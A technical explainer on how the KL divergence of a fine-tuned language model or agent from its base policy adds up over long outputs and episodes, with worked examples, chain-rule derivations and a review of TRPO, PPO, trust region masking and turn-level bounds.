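# How KL divergence from a base policy accumulates over long sequences and episodes

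## What KL divergence measures and why it adds up over a sequence

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, which are words and word fragments. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. Developers often start from an existing policy, such as a model pretrained on a large body of text, and train it further to earn more reward. Rewards only approximate what the developers want, so training hard on a reward can produce strange, unintended text or behaviour. To limit this, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, called the base policy, and restrain the trained policy from moving too far from it.

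The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Developers use either a KL penalty, which subtracts a fixed coefficient times the divergence from the training objective, or a KL budget, which caps the divergence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a pretrained language model into an assistant, uses a penalty, while the older trust-region methods cap how far one update may move the policy at each step.

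Either device can apply to a single step (the per-step KL, or per-token KL when the steps are tokens) or to a whole output or episode (the total KL). The total depends on both the per-step KL and the horizon, the number of steps, which can run to many thousands for a language model. A limit that looks tight for one token can therefore let the distribution over whole outputs move far from the base policy's.

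### A single choice

Suppose a policy must choose between A and B. The base policy chooses A with probability $q$, and the trained policy chooses A with probability $p$. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the base policy is

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Each logarithm compares an option's probability under the two policies. The weights are the trained policy's probabilities, so the divergence is the average log-ratio over options drawn from the trained policy. With more options, the sum runs over all of them. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) defines the divergence this way with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

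If the base policy chooses A half the time and the trained policy chooses A 57% of the time, the divergence is 0.57 × ln 1.14 + 0.43 × ln 0.86. That is 0.0747 − 0.0649, or about 0.0098 nats.

The divergence is zero only when the two policies agree exactly, and infinite if the trained policy can take an action to which the base policy gives probability zero. It also depends on the order in which the policies are compared. Going from a base probability of 1% to a trained probability of 50% gives a divergence of 1.6 nats, but going from 50% to 1% gives 0.64. The order used here, trained policy against base policy, gives a large divergence when the trained policy takes up actions that the base policy hardly ever takes. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason KL divergence appeals as a safety measure. Raising an action's probability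 from 50% to 51% adds 0.0002 nats, while raising it by about the same amount from one in a million to 1% adds 0.08 nats, about 400 times as much.

Cohen and colleagues also interpret KL divergence as evidence. Suppose an observer watches the actions and tries to tell which of the two policies produced them. If the trained policy did, the KL divergence is the average amount of evidence the observer gains for the right answer. A single choice with a probability of 57% under one policy and 50% under the other gives almost no evidence, but the evidence adds up over a long run of such choices.

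### Why the divergences add up

Let $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ be an output of $T$ tokens, and write $y_{<t}$ for the prefix, meaning all the tokens before position $t$. Call the trained policy $\pi$ and the base policy $\pi_0$, and leave the prompt out of the notation. A model that writes one token after another gives a whole output the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}), \qquad \pi_0(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

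The total KL is the average log-ratio over whole outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the two sums can change places:

$$= \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

The log-ratio at position $t$ involves only the tokens up to $t$. For any such beginning, the probabilities of all the possible continuations add up to 1, so the later tokens drop out. What remains splits into the probability of the prefix and the probability of the next token:

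$$= \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{y_{<t}} \pi(y_{<t}) \sum_{y_t} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

The innermost sum is the per-step KL at that prefix, which gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same steps in their proof in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. The result is an exact equality that holds even when the tokens depend on one another.

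The subscript $y_{<t}\sim\pi$ means that the average at each position runs over prefixes sampled from the trained policy. Averaging the per-token KL over prefixes from the base policy gives a different number, sometimes a much smaller one. Suppose the first token determines whether an output takes route A or route B, and that the base policy takes route B 10% of the time and the trained policy 90%. After that token, the two policies agree perfectly on route A, but on route B they differ by 0.05 nats per token for 200 tokens, or 10 nats in total. The first token contributes 1.76 nats. The total KL is therefore 1.76 + 0.9 × 10, or about 10.8 nats. Averaging over the base policy's outputs would instead give 1.76 + 0.1 × 10, or about 2.8 nats, because the base policy rarely takes route B.

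The formula above applies to sequences of a fixed length, but real outputs vary in length. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes a maximum length and treats the end-of-text token as absorbing, meaning that once it appears, both policies repeat it with probability 1 up to the maximum. These repeated tokens add nothing to the KL divergence because the two policies have identical distributions at those positions. The chain rule then holds as before, with $T$ as the maximum length.

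### Episodes in an environment

An agent that calls tools or talks to a user does not write its whole history alone. Between its actions come search results, error messages and replies, none of which it controls. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of such an episode as a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each new state $s_{t+1}$ that follows from state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. With $h_t$ for the history up to step $t$,

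$$\pi(\text{episode}) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The episode's probability under the base policy has $\pi_0$ in place of $\pi$ and the same $P$, since both policies act in the same environment. The environment factors therefore cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. Only the ratios of action probabilities remain, so the argument from the previous section applies. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) prove that the total KL for a whole conversation is the expected sum of the per-step divergences, over episodes that the trained policy produces in that environment. They point out that a step may be a complete reply or a single token. The total is the same either way, because the chain rule also applies inside each reply.

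Because of this cancellation, a tool result or a user's reply, however important, adds nothing to an agent's divergence from the base policy. The divergence depends on how unusual an action is for the base policy, not on the action's consequences.

The environment still affects the total indirectly, because it determines which histories the agent encounters. Lang and colleagues average over what the environment does, while Cohen and colleagues take the worst case, the sequence of observations that makes the divergence largest. For example, an agent might match the base policy except after one observation that occurs in one episode in a thousand. If it diverges by 50 nats after that observation, the average total is 0.05 nats and the worst-case total is 50. A developer who worries about what an agent does in rare circumstances has good reason to prefer the worst-case measure, though it is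 harder to estimate from samples.

### A small tilt over 100 and 1,000 steps

In the earlier example, the policy chooses A 57% of the time and the base policy chooses A 50% of the time. If both keep these probabilities at every step, whatever came before, the per-step KL is 0.0098 nats after every prefix, and the total KL is 0.0098 nats times the number of steps.

After 100 steps the total KL divergence is about 0.98 nats. The base policy produces at least 55 A's in about 18% of its runs, and the trained policy does so in about 69%. An observer who started with even odds on which policy produced a run would typically end up with odds of less than 3 to 1 for the right one.

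After 1,000 steps the total is about 9.8 nats, and the two policies' distributions barely overlap. The base policy produces at least 550 A's in just under 0.1% of its runs, while the trained policy does so in about 90%. The observer's typical odds are now nearly 19,000 to 1. The divergence at each step is still 0.0098 nats, so inspecting one step, or the per-step average, would not show this growth.

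How much the two policies differ in behaviour depends only on the total KL. For a small tilt from 50% to $50\% + \delta$, the per-step KL is about $2\delta^2$ nats. Entesari and colleagues prove a general form: for a small change to a model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, the per-token KL is about half the variance of that change under the base policy. Over $T$ steps, the tilt raises the average number of A's by $\delta T$, and the standard deviation of that number under the base policy is $\sqrt{T}/2$. The shift is therefore $2\delta\sqrt{T}$ standard deviations, which is the square root of twice the total KL. At 9.8 nats that is about 4.4 standard deviations. It would also be 4.4 at 10,000 steps if the trained policy chose A only 52.2% of the time, because the total KL would be about the same. A policy that still chooses A 57% of the time over 10,000 steps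 reaches 98 nats and almost always produces more than 5,500 A's, which the base policy would do less than once in $10^{22}$ runs.

### What a total leaves room for

A developer who limits the total KL usually wants to know about some particular event: the output contains instructions for a weapon, say, or the agent deletes a file it should not touch. Let the event have probability $q$ under the base policy and $p$ under the trained policy. Sorting all outputs into those where the event happens and those where it does not throws away information, and throwing away information can only reduce a KL divergence. Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality, and here it gives

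$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) \le \text{total KL}.$$

*ThinkSafe*, a 2026 paper on the safety of reasoning models, derives the gap between the two sides. The total equals $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ plus two nonnegative terms: $p$ times the divergence among outputs where the event happens, and $1-p$ times the divergence among outputs where it does not.

If the trained policy makes the event certain, then $p = 1$, the last term vanishes, and $\mathrm{kl}(1,q) = \ln(1/q)$, so the total KL is at least $\ln(1/q)$ nats. A policy reaches this minimum exactly if its outputs have the same distribution as those obtained by sampling from the base policy until the event happens and keeping only that last sample. This policy makes the event certain without changing the relative probabilities of the outputs in which it happens. For an event with a probability of one in a million under the base policy, its total KL is $\ln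 10^6$, or about 13.8 nats.

Whether 13.8 nats is a lot depends on the sequence length. Spread over 20 tokens, it is 0.69 nats per token, which is easy to notice. Spread over 1,400 tokens, it is about 0.0098 nats per token, the same as the 57% policy. Over 1,000 tokens, the 57% policy accumulates 9.8 nats and reaches 550 A's in nine runs out of ten. A policy that chose A about 55% of the time, and adjusted that rate whenever the count ran ahead or behind, could reach 550 in every run with a total KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.00087)$, about 7.1 nats.

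The divergence also does not depend on whether the event is good or bad. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, uses the same inequality to find the least divergence needed to raise a model's success rate. Raising the success rate on a problem from the base policy's 1% to 90% takes at least 3.8 nats. So a budget tight enough to keep every one-in-a-million event improbable would also keep the trained policy from learning to solve problems that the base policy solves once in a million attempts.

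A formula for $p$ itself is often handier than $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$. Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive one by expanding the definition:

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{1}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1}{1-q} + \big[\,p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\,\big].$$

The middle term is never negative, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side smaller. The bracket reaches its lowest value, $-\ln 2$, when $p$ is one half. Therefore $\mathrm{kl}(p,q) \ge p\ln(1/q) - \ln 2$, and since the total KL is at least $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$,

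$$p \le \frac{\text{total KL} + \ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}.$$

For a one-in-a-million event and a total KL divergence of 1 nat, the bound is 1.69 / 13.8, or about 12%. Solving $\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = 1$ numerically gives the true maximum, about 9.5%, so the simple formula is fairly close here. At 9.8 nats, the total for the 57% policy after 1,000 steps, the bound is 76% and the true maximum is about 75%.

The bound stops being useful once its right-hand side reaches 1, since no probability can exceed 1. That happens when the total KL reaches $\ln(1/q) - \ln 2$, which is 13.1 nats for the one-in-a-million event. At 0.0098 nats a step, a policy gets there after about 1,340 steps. From 1,405 steps, the total is large enough for the event to be certain. The bound stops being useful sooner for more common events, at 3.9 nats for an event the base policy produces once in a hundred outputs.

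The formula is too loose when the total KL is very small. At a total KL of exactly zero, the two policies are identical and the event still has probability one in a million, yet the formula allows 5%, all of it from the $\ln 2$. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) gives a bound for harmful responses that is tighter near zero. It limits the trained model's rate of harm to the base model's rate plus $\sqrt{2 \times \text{total KL}}$. With 0.0001 nats for a whole response, this adds 1.4 percentage points. However, this bound ignores how rare the event was, and it gives no limit below 100% once the total KL reaches half a nat, which takes the 57% policy 51 steps.

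Both formulas give upper bounds. With a total of 13.8 nats, a one-in-a-million event could have become likely, but the total doesn't show that one has. How the trained policy diverges from the base policy depends on the reward and, as the next part shows, on the form of the limit.

### Caps and prices

Developers can cap the divergence at each step or over the whole sequence, or they can penalize the total or the average per token. These four methods behave very differently as the sequence gets longer.

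If the KL at each step is at most $\varepsilon$ nats for every prefix, then by the chain rule the total over $T$ steps is a sum of $T$ averages, each at most $\varepsilon$. The total is therefore at most $\varepsilon T$, a bound that grows in proportion to the horizon. Meng and colleagues prove a version of this for a policy that combines two language models, taking each token from the first when their per-token KL is at most $\varepsilon$ and from the second otherwise. This policy's total KL from the second model is at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of steps taken from the first. They add that for a base model and its fine-tuned descendant, the average per-token KL is typically far below $\varepsilon$, so a proportional bound can greatly overstate the total.

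A per-step cap blocks abrupt departures from the base policy that a cap on the total would allow. If a token has a base probability of 0.1%, making it certain at one position adds 6.9 nats of KL, which fits within a total cap of 10 nats. Under a per-step cap of 0.0098 nats, the token's probability can rise only to about 0.8%. The per-step cap still allows gradual departures, like the slow accumulation of A's.

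A cap of $B$ nats on the total KL divergence stays the same however long the output is. The average allowed per step is $B/T$, which shrinks as the output length $T$ grows. Cohen and colleagues analyse a limit of this kind over an agent's whole lifetime.

A price on the total works indirectly, and the size of the reward decides what it permits. With coefficient $\beta$ and reward $R$, the objective is

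$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The base policy has zero divergence from itself, so $J(\pi_0)$ is just its expected reward. If the trained policy scores at least as well as the base policy on this objective, then $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[R]$, and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[R]}{\beta}.$$

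The total KL is at most the reward gain divided by the KL penalty coefficient, regardless of sequence length. If a grader gives each output one score between 0 and 1, the gain cannot exceed 1, so with a coefficient of 0.1 the total KL cannot exceed 10 nats.

Lang and colleagues, for example, compare whole conversations by the probability that a judge prefers one to the other, and subtract a coefficient $\alpha$ times the total KL from a reference policy. At the equilibrium their algorithm is designed to find, the trained policy's probability of beating the reference policy, minus this penalty, is at least one half. Since that probability is at most one, the total KL is at most $1/(2\alpha)$, however many turns the conversation has.

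If the policy instead earns reward at every step, the possible gain grows with the horizon. The 57% policy is the best response to a reward of 1 for each A and 0 for each B when $\beta$ is about 3.5. Entesari and colleagues give the general solution, in which the best policy multiplies the base probability of each output by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here each A contributes a factor of $e^{1/3.5}$, about 1.33, which raises the odds of A from even to 1.33 to 1, or 57%, at every step and for any horizon. The total KL therefore keeps growing with the horizon, from 0.98 nats at 100 steps to 9.8 at 1,000. With the same $\beta$ but a single reward of 1 for reaching 550 A's in 1,000 steps, the best policy multiplies the odds of that event by 1.33 only once. The event's probability rises from 0.087% to about 0.115%, and the total KL stays below a ten-thousandth of a nat.

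Tirumala and colleagues use an objective that adds the agent's reward at each step and subtracts a penalty for its divergence from the base policy at that step. They discount both terms, so later steps count for less. Discounting bounds the discounted total of the divergence, but the undiscounted total can still grow without limit over a long episode if the agent keeps collecting reward.

A language model's KL penalty is usually a sum of per-token terms over the output. By the chain rule, that sum, averaged over the trained policy's outputs, is the total KL, so the penalty applies to the total even though the code computes it token by token. The common worry that a per-token penalty allows large totals on long outputs is therefore justified if the available reward grows with length, but not if each output earns one reward with a fixed maximum and the coefficient stays the same.

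Penalizing the per-token average KL instead of the total allows more total divergence as sequences get longer. Dividing the total by $T$ before multiplying by the coefficient $\beta$ is the same as using a coefficient of $\beta/T$ on the total, so for outputs of a fixed length $T$, the bound on total KL becomes $T$ times the reward gain divided by $\beta$. This bound grows in proportion to $T$ even when the reward has a ceiling, and with $T^2$ if reward accrues at every step. A coefficient of 10 on the average is equivalent to a coefficient on the total of 0.1 at 100 steps and 0.001 at 10,000 steps.

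The figures below assume a coefficient or cap chosen so that most rows start at 10 nats.

| Arrangement | Largest total KL over $T$ steps | At 100 steps | At 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 0.01 nats at each step | $0.01 \times T$ | 1 nat | 100 nats |
| Cap of 10 nats on the total | 10 | 10 nats | 10 nats |
| Price of 0.1 on the total, one reward between 0 and 1 per output | gain ÷ 0.1 | 10 nats | 10 nats |
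| Price of 0.1 on the total, reward of up to 0.01 at every step | gain ÷ 0.1, with the gain growing as $0.01 \times T$ | 10 nats | 1,000 nats |
| Price of 10 on the per-token average, one reward between 0 and 1 per output | $T$ × gain ÷ 10 | 10 nats | 1,000 nats |

The rows with a penalty carry a weaker guarantee than the rows with a cap. Their bound is guaranteed only if the trained policy does at least as well as the base policy on the penalised objective. The best possible policy always does, because the base policy is itself a candidate, but training does not always find the best policy, and a failed run can end below the base policy with any amount of divergence. The bound also depends on how large the gain can be. A pass-or-fail test has an obvious maximum, but a learned reward model with an unrestricted score has none, so the formula allows a very large total divergence for a policy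 that finds a way to raise that score very high.

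## Per-step limits in reinforcement learning, from TRPO to 4,000-token outputs

Caps on the per-step KL are older than the training of language models. In 2015 John Schulman and colleagues published trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which they tested on simulated robots and Atari games. In each round, TRPO collects episodes with the current policy and uses them to look for a better one. The new policy must stay inside a "trust region", which means that its KL divergence from the previous policy, averaged over the states in the collected episodes, may not exceed a small cap, typically 0.01 nats. The next round starts from the new policy and centres the region on it. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, uses the same kind of cap and also limits quantities such as how often a robot enters a forbidden area.

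These caps limit how far each update moves a policy from the previous one, so that episodes from the previous policy still give a reasonably accurate estimate of how the new one would perform. The estimate gets worse as the two policies move apart. Because the previous policy changes with every update, the caps don't tie the policy to a fixed base policy.

TRPO also computes the divergence in the opposite order, averaging the log-ratio over the previous policy's actions. The two orders give nearly the same value for small changes to common actions, but they can differ widely when a rare action becomes much more likely. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 1% adds 0.08 nats in the usual order but only 0.01 in TRPO's, so a single TRPO update could make nearly all of that change without exceeding its cap.

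### Why the error grows with the square of the horizon

Let $\mu$ be the previous policy and $\pi$ the new one, and suppose that a reward between 0 and 1 arrives after the last of $T$ steps. The advantage $A_t(h, a)$ is how much the expected reward rises if the previous policy takes action $a$ after history $h$, instead of choosing as it normally would. Sham Kakade and John Langford proved in 2002 that the new policy's gain in expected reward equals the expected sum of the advantages of the actions it takes:

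$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)}\big[A_t(h_t, a)\big].$$

The histories in this formula have to come from the new policy, which has not run yet, so TRPO uses histories from the previous policy instead. Researchers call the result a surrogate objective.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, set out the classical argument for how large the surrogate's error can be. It uses total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event. If one policy chooses A over B 57% of the time and the other does so 50% of the time, the distance is 0.07. They assume that after any history, the two policies' next-step distributions are at most $d$ apart.

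The error at step $t$ is a product of two changes. One is the change in behaviour at step $t$ itself. The previous policy's average advantage is zero by definition, so the new policy's average advantage comes entirely from the differences in action probabilities, and it cannot exceed $2d$. The other is the change in which histories the policy has reached by then. At each earlier step the two policies part ways with probability at most $d$, so by step $t$ their distributions over histories are at most $(t-1)d$ apart. A further factor of 2 enters because the shift can move probability from the histories with the lowest average advantage to those with the highest. The error at step $t$ is therefore at most $4(t-1)d^2$, and over all steps

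$$\text{error} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} 4(t-1)d^2 = 2T(T-1)d^2.$$

Doubling the horizon doubles both the number of steps that can contribute an error and the average shift in histories, so the bound roughly quadruples.

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between any two distributions is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For the 57% policy, this bound is $\sqrt{0.0098/2}$, or 0.07, which is almost exactly the true distance. If the per-step KL is at most $\varepsilon$ nats after every history, then $d^2 \le \varepsilon/2$ and the error is at most $T(T-1)\,\varepsilon$.

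TRPO and CPO state their bounds for discounted rewards, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$, and both bounds grow with its square. CPO replaces TRPO's worst-case divergence over all states with an average over the states that the previous policy visits, which is easier to estimate. Schulman and colleagues found that, even at 100 steps, the penalty from their theory would allow only very small updates, so their practical algorithm uses a looser cap on the divergence that they chose by experiment. The theorem motivated this cap, but its guarantee does not cover the updates that TRPO actually made.

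### A bound of 1,677 on a reward of at most 1

Li and colleagues apply the classical bound to language models, where the previous policy is the version of the model that generated the training text. That version can differ from the one in training even before any update, because developers commonly generate text with one software package and compute updates with another, and the two round numbers differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, a rounding difference can change which sub-networks are used and move a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001. In systems that generate and train at the same time, the generating model may also be several updates old.

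A per-token KL of 0.0001 nats is roughly the KL between choosing one of two tokens 50% and 50.7% of the time. If the per-token KL never exceeds that, the classical bound on the surrogate's error over 100 tokens is 100 × 99 × 0.0001 = 0.99, which is already close to useless for a reward between 0 and 1. Over 4,096 tokens, the bound is 1,677.

Li and colleagues derive several tighter bounds for the same length:

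| Bound on the surrogate's error | Assumptions | Growth with length $T$ | Value at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Per-token KL at most 0.0001 nats | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Pinsker's inequality on whole prefixes | The same | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| Mixed, with KL | Also a total KL of 0.01 nats | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Mixed, with total variation | Also total variation of 0.005 per token and 0.05 over the whole output | $T$ | 4.1 |

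The drop from 1,677 to 35.0 comes from a better estimate of how far the histories shift. The classical argument adds up the chance that the two policies diverge at each earlier token. By the last token this sum is 4,095 × 0.0071, or about 29, although no probability can exceed 1. Li and colleagues instead use the chain rule to bound the KL divergence between the two distributions over prefixes by $(t-1)\,\varepsilon$, and then apply Pinsker's inequality once. This limits the shift to at most $\sqrt{(t-1)\,\varepsilon/2}$, which is 0.45 at the last token. Summing over positions gives $\tfrac{4}{3}T^{3/2}\varepsilon$.

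The two smaller figures, 8.2 and 4.1, require more information about the policies. If the total KL is $K$ nats, the shift in histories is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ at every position, and the bound becomes $2T\sqrt{\varepsilon K}$. Setting $K$ to 0.01, about a fortieth of what the per-token cap allows, gives 8.2. With $K$ at the maximum the cap allows, the same formula gives 52, which is worse than the 35.0. The 4.1 comes from assuming smaller total variation distances directly instead of deriving them from KL, which avoids the slack in Pinsker's inequality.

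Li and colleagues describe their result as the first non-vacuous guarantee of improvement for long outputs, and their bound of 4.1 is 409 times smaller than 1,677. But a reward between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, and every bound in the table is larger than that. The new policy is guaranteed to be better only if the surrogate's estimated gain exceeds the bound. Here the estimate would have to exceed 4.1, which would make it badly wrong. The 4.1 bound also assumes that the two policies' distributions over whole outputs are only 0.05 apart in total variation, and that alone limits the change in expected reward to 0.05.

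The new bounds help with shorter outputs. At 0.0001 nats per token, the classical bound stays below 1 up to about 100 tokens, and the $T^{3/2}$ bound up to about 380. To bring the $T^{3/2}$ bound below 1 at 4,096 tokens, a developer would need to cap the per-token KL at about 0.000003 nats.

### What the chain rule gives directly

A much shorter calculation gives a useful bound. If each of 4,096 tokens contributes at most 0.0001 nats, the total KL is at most 0.41 nats by the chain rule. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two distributions over outputs is then at most $\sqrt{0.41/2}$, or about 0.45. Since the reward lies between 0 and 1, its expected value changes by at most about 0.45.

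In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general bound. If outputs have at most $T$ tokens and an average per-token KL of $\bar\varepsilon$, the expected value of a reward that varies by at most $B$ changes by at most $B\sqrt{T\bar\varepsilon/2}$. The bound grows with the square root of the length. At 0.0001 nats per token, it reaches $B$ at 20,000 tokens and is no longer useful, because the expected reward can't change by more than $B$ anyway.

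The change in average reward can come fairly close to 0.45. Suppose the previous policy chooses A half the time, the new policy chooses A 50.7% of the time, and the grader gives a reward of 1 to an output with more than 2,062 A's among its 4,096 tokens. The previous policy earns the reward about 33% of the time and the new one about 67%, a change of 0.35.

The figures 0.45 and 1,677 bound different quantities. TRPO uses the classical bound, here 1,677, to limit the error of the surrogate and so prove that an update improves the policy. The chain-rule bound limits how much one update can change the expected reward, to 0.45 in either direction, but doesn't guarantee that the reward goes up. It is the relevant bound for how far behaviour can move, and it doesn't need the surrogate.

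### Clipping tokens and masking sequences

Many developers train language models without an explicit cap on KL divergence, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or one of its descendants. Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017 as a simpler substitute for TRPO. PPO clips the ratio between a sampled token's probability under the new policy and its probability under the previous one, commonly to a range of 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, once a token with a positive advantage has become 1.2 times as likely as before, raising its probability further does not improve the objective.

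Clipping removes the incentive to raise the ratio past 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage, but it does not enforce a limit on the KL divergence, because updates driven by other tokens can still push the ratio higher. Clipping is also one-sided. When a token has a negative advantage and a ratio far above 1.2, PPO uses the unclipped ratio, so training can strongly correct a bad action that has become too likely. Li and colleagues point out that this goes wrong when the large ratio comes from rounding. If rounding makes a mixture-of-experts model switch sub-networks, the ratio can reach about 900, and PPO then makes a very large update in response to noise.

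They base their alternative on the fact that their bounds depend on the largest per-token KL, which can be large even when the total KL is small. The proof has the same form as the earlier example of an agent that departs from the base policy only after a rare observation. If the KL between the two policies is 1 nat after one prefix of probability $p$ and zero after every other prefix, the total KL is $p$ nats, but the largest per-token KL is 1 nat.

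Trust Region Masking therefore checks every token of a sampled output. The system stores the old policy's probabilities when it generates the text, and training already computes the new policy's, so the method can calculate the exact KL over the full vocabulary at each position. If the KL at any position exceeds a threshold, the method drops the entire output from the update. Dropping only that token would keep the later tokens, which follow a prefix that the new policy might rarely produce.

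Li and colleagues acknowledge, however, that masking cannot create the guarantee. Their theorem requires the per-token KL to stay below the threshold after every prefix the policy can reach, in which case masking never removes anything. If the KL exceeds the threshold after some prefix, masking removes some outputs but leaves the two policies just as far apart, and the theorem does not apply. Li and colleagues instead use the share of accepted outputs to test whether the assumption is plausible, and drop the outliers to make the update less noisy. They recommend an acceptance rate above 70%.

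A rule based on the worst token also penalises longer outputs. If each token had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of exceeding the threshold, the rule would reject about 4% of 400-token outputs and 34% of 4,096-token outputs. Li and colleagues propose variants that correct for this.

Li and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems and evaluating it on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). With PPO clipping, the gap between the generating model's probabilities and those of the model in training widened, and the score fell. Thresholds of 0.05 nats on the worst token and 0.001 nats on the average token each kept training stable. Looser thresholds of 0.1 and 0.002 nats failed separately but worked together.

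These results support masking as a way to stabilise training, but they don't support the theorem. The worst-token threshold of 0.05 nats is 500 times the 0.0001 in the table of bounds. With that cap alone, the $T^{3/2}$ argument gives an error bound of about 2,600 at 4,096 tokens, and the chain rule allows a total KL of 205 nats. The average-token threshold of 0.001 limits the total to 4.1 nats over the same length, which is still enough to make a one-in-fifty event certain. The experiment covers only one model and one exam of 30 problems.

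### Limits on turns and whole trajectories

An agent's episode consists of turns, each a complete message or tool call of perhaps hundreds of tokens. The environment responds only at the end of a turn, so several 2026 papers treat the turn or the whole trajectory, rather than the token, as the unit to control.

In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) redo the classical argument with each turn as a single action. The error of a surrogate that corrects for the probability of the whole turn grows with the square of the number of turns. A surrogate that corrects one token at a time has an extra error, because the prefixes inside each turn still come from the previous policy. To compare the two, Ren and colleagues use the chain rule to convert a per-token cap into a per-turn cap.

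In an episode of ten 400-token turns, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token, each turn diverges by at most 0.04 nats. The bound on the turn-level error is 3.6, and the token-level correction adds at most 160. The classical bound for the same 4,000 tokens is 1,600. Working with turns therefore removes most of the growth, but even a bound of 3.6 is too loose to guarantee anything when the reward is at most 1.

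Ren and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on web search, tool use and office automation. They clipped the probability ratio of each complete turn, which is the product of its tokens' ratios. A ratio of 1.01 is a small change for one token, but if every token in a 400-token turn has that ratio, the turn's ratio is about 53, far outside any usual clipping range. They then repeated the training with each token's ratio clipped separately and the rest of the method unchanged. On GAIA, a test of general research tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 39.5% of tasks with turn ratios and 36.4% with token ratios. On BrowseComp-Plus, a web-search test, it solved 48.1% and 45.7%. Turn ratios gave better results on every measure at both sizes, mostly by one to three points. Since Ren and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from each run, the smallest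 gaps may not mean much.

*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also works turn by turn, but it changes the order of training and keeps token-level clipping. It trains the last turn first, freezes it, and then moves back to the turn before. When it trains an early turn, it generates the rest of the episode with the updated policy for the later turns instead of an outdated one. The paper reports gains of 21.5% over methods that treat the whole trajectory as one sequence and 10.8% over other turn-level methods. RTPO also changes how the agent assigns credit to each turn, so these gains do not isolate the effect of reducing divergence.

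*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more cleanly whether to limit divergence per token or per episode. The method generates training episodes with models that are several updates old, and accepts or rejects each episode by its average divergence. To save compute, it measures only how much the probability of the sampled token has changed at each position, which gives a lower bound on the full per-token KL. Two training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used this measure with the same threshold of 0.001 nats, but one dropped whole episodes and the other dropped single tokens.

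The run that dropped whole episodes stayed stable for 2,160 updates and scored 53.1% on AMC23, a set of competition problems. The run that dropped single tokens reached 51.9% but had collapsed by update 1,237, with its score down to 26.3% and its average training reward down from 0.18 to 0.01. This fits the explanation that a dropped token remains in the prefix of every token after it.

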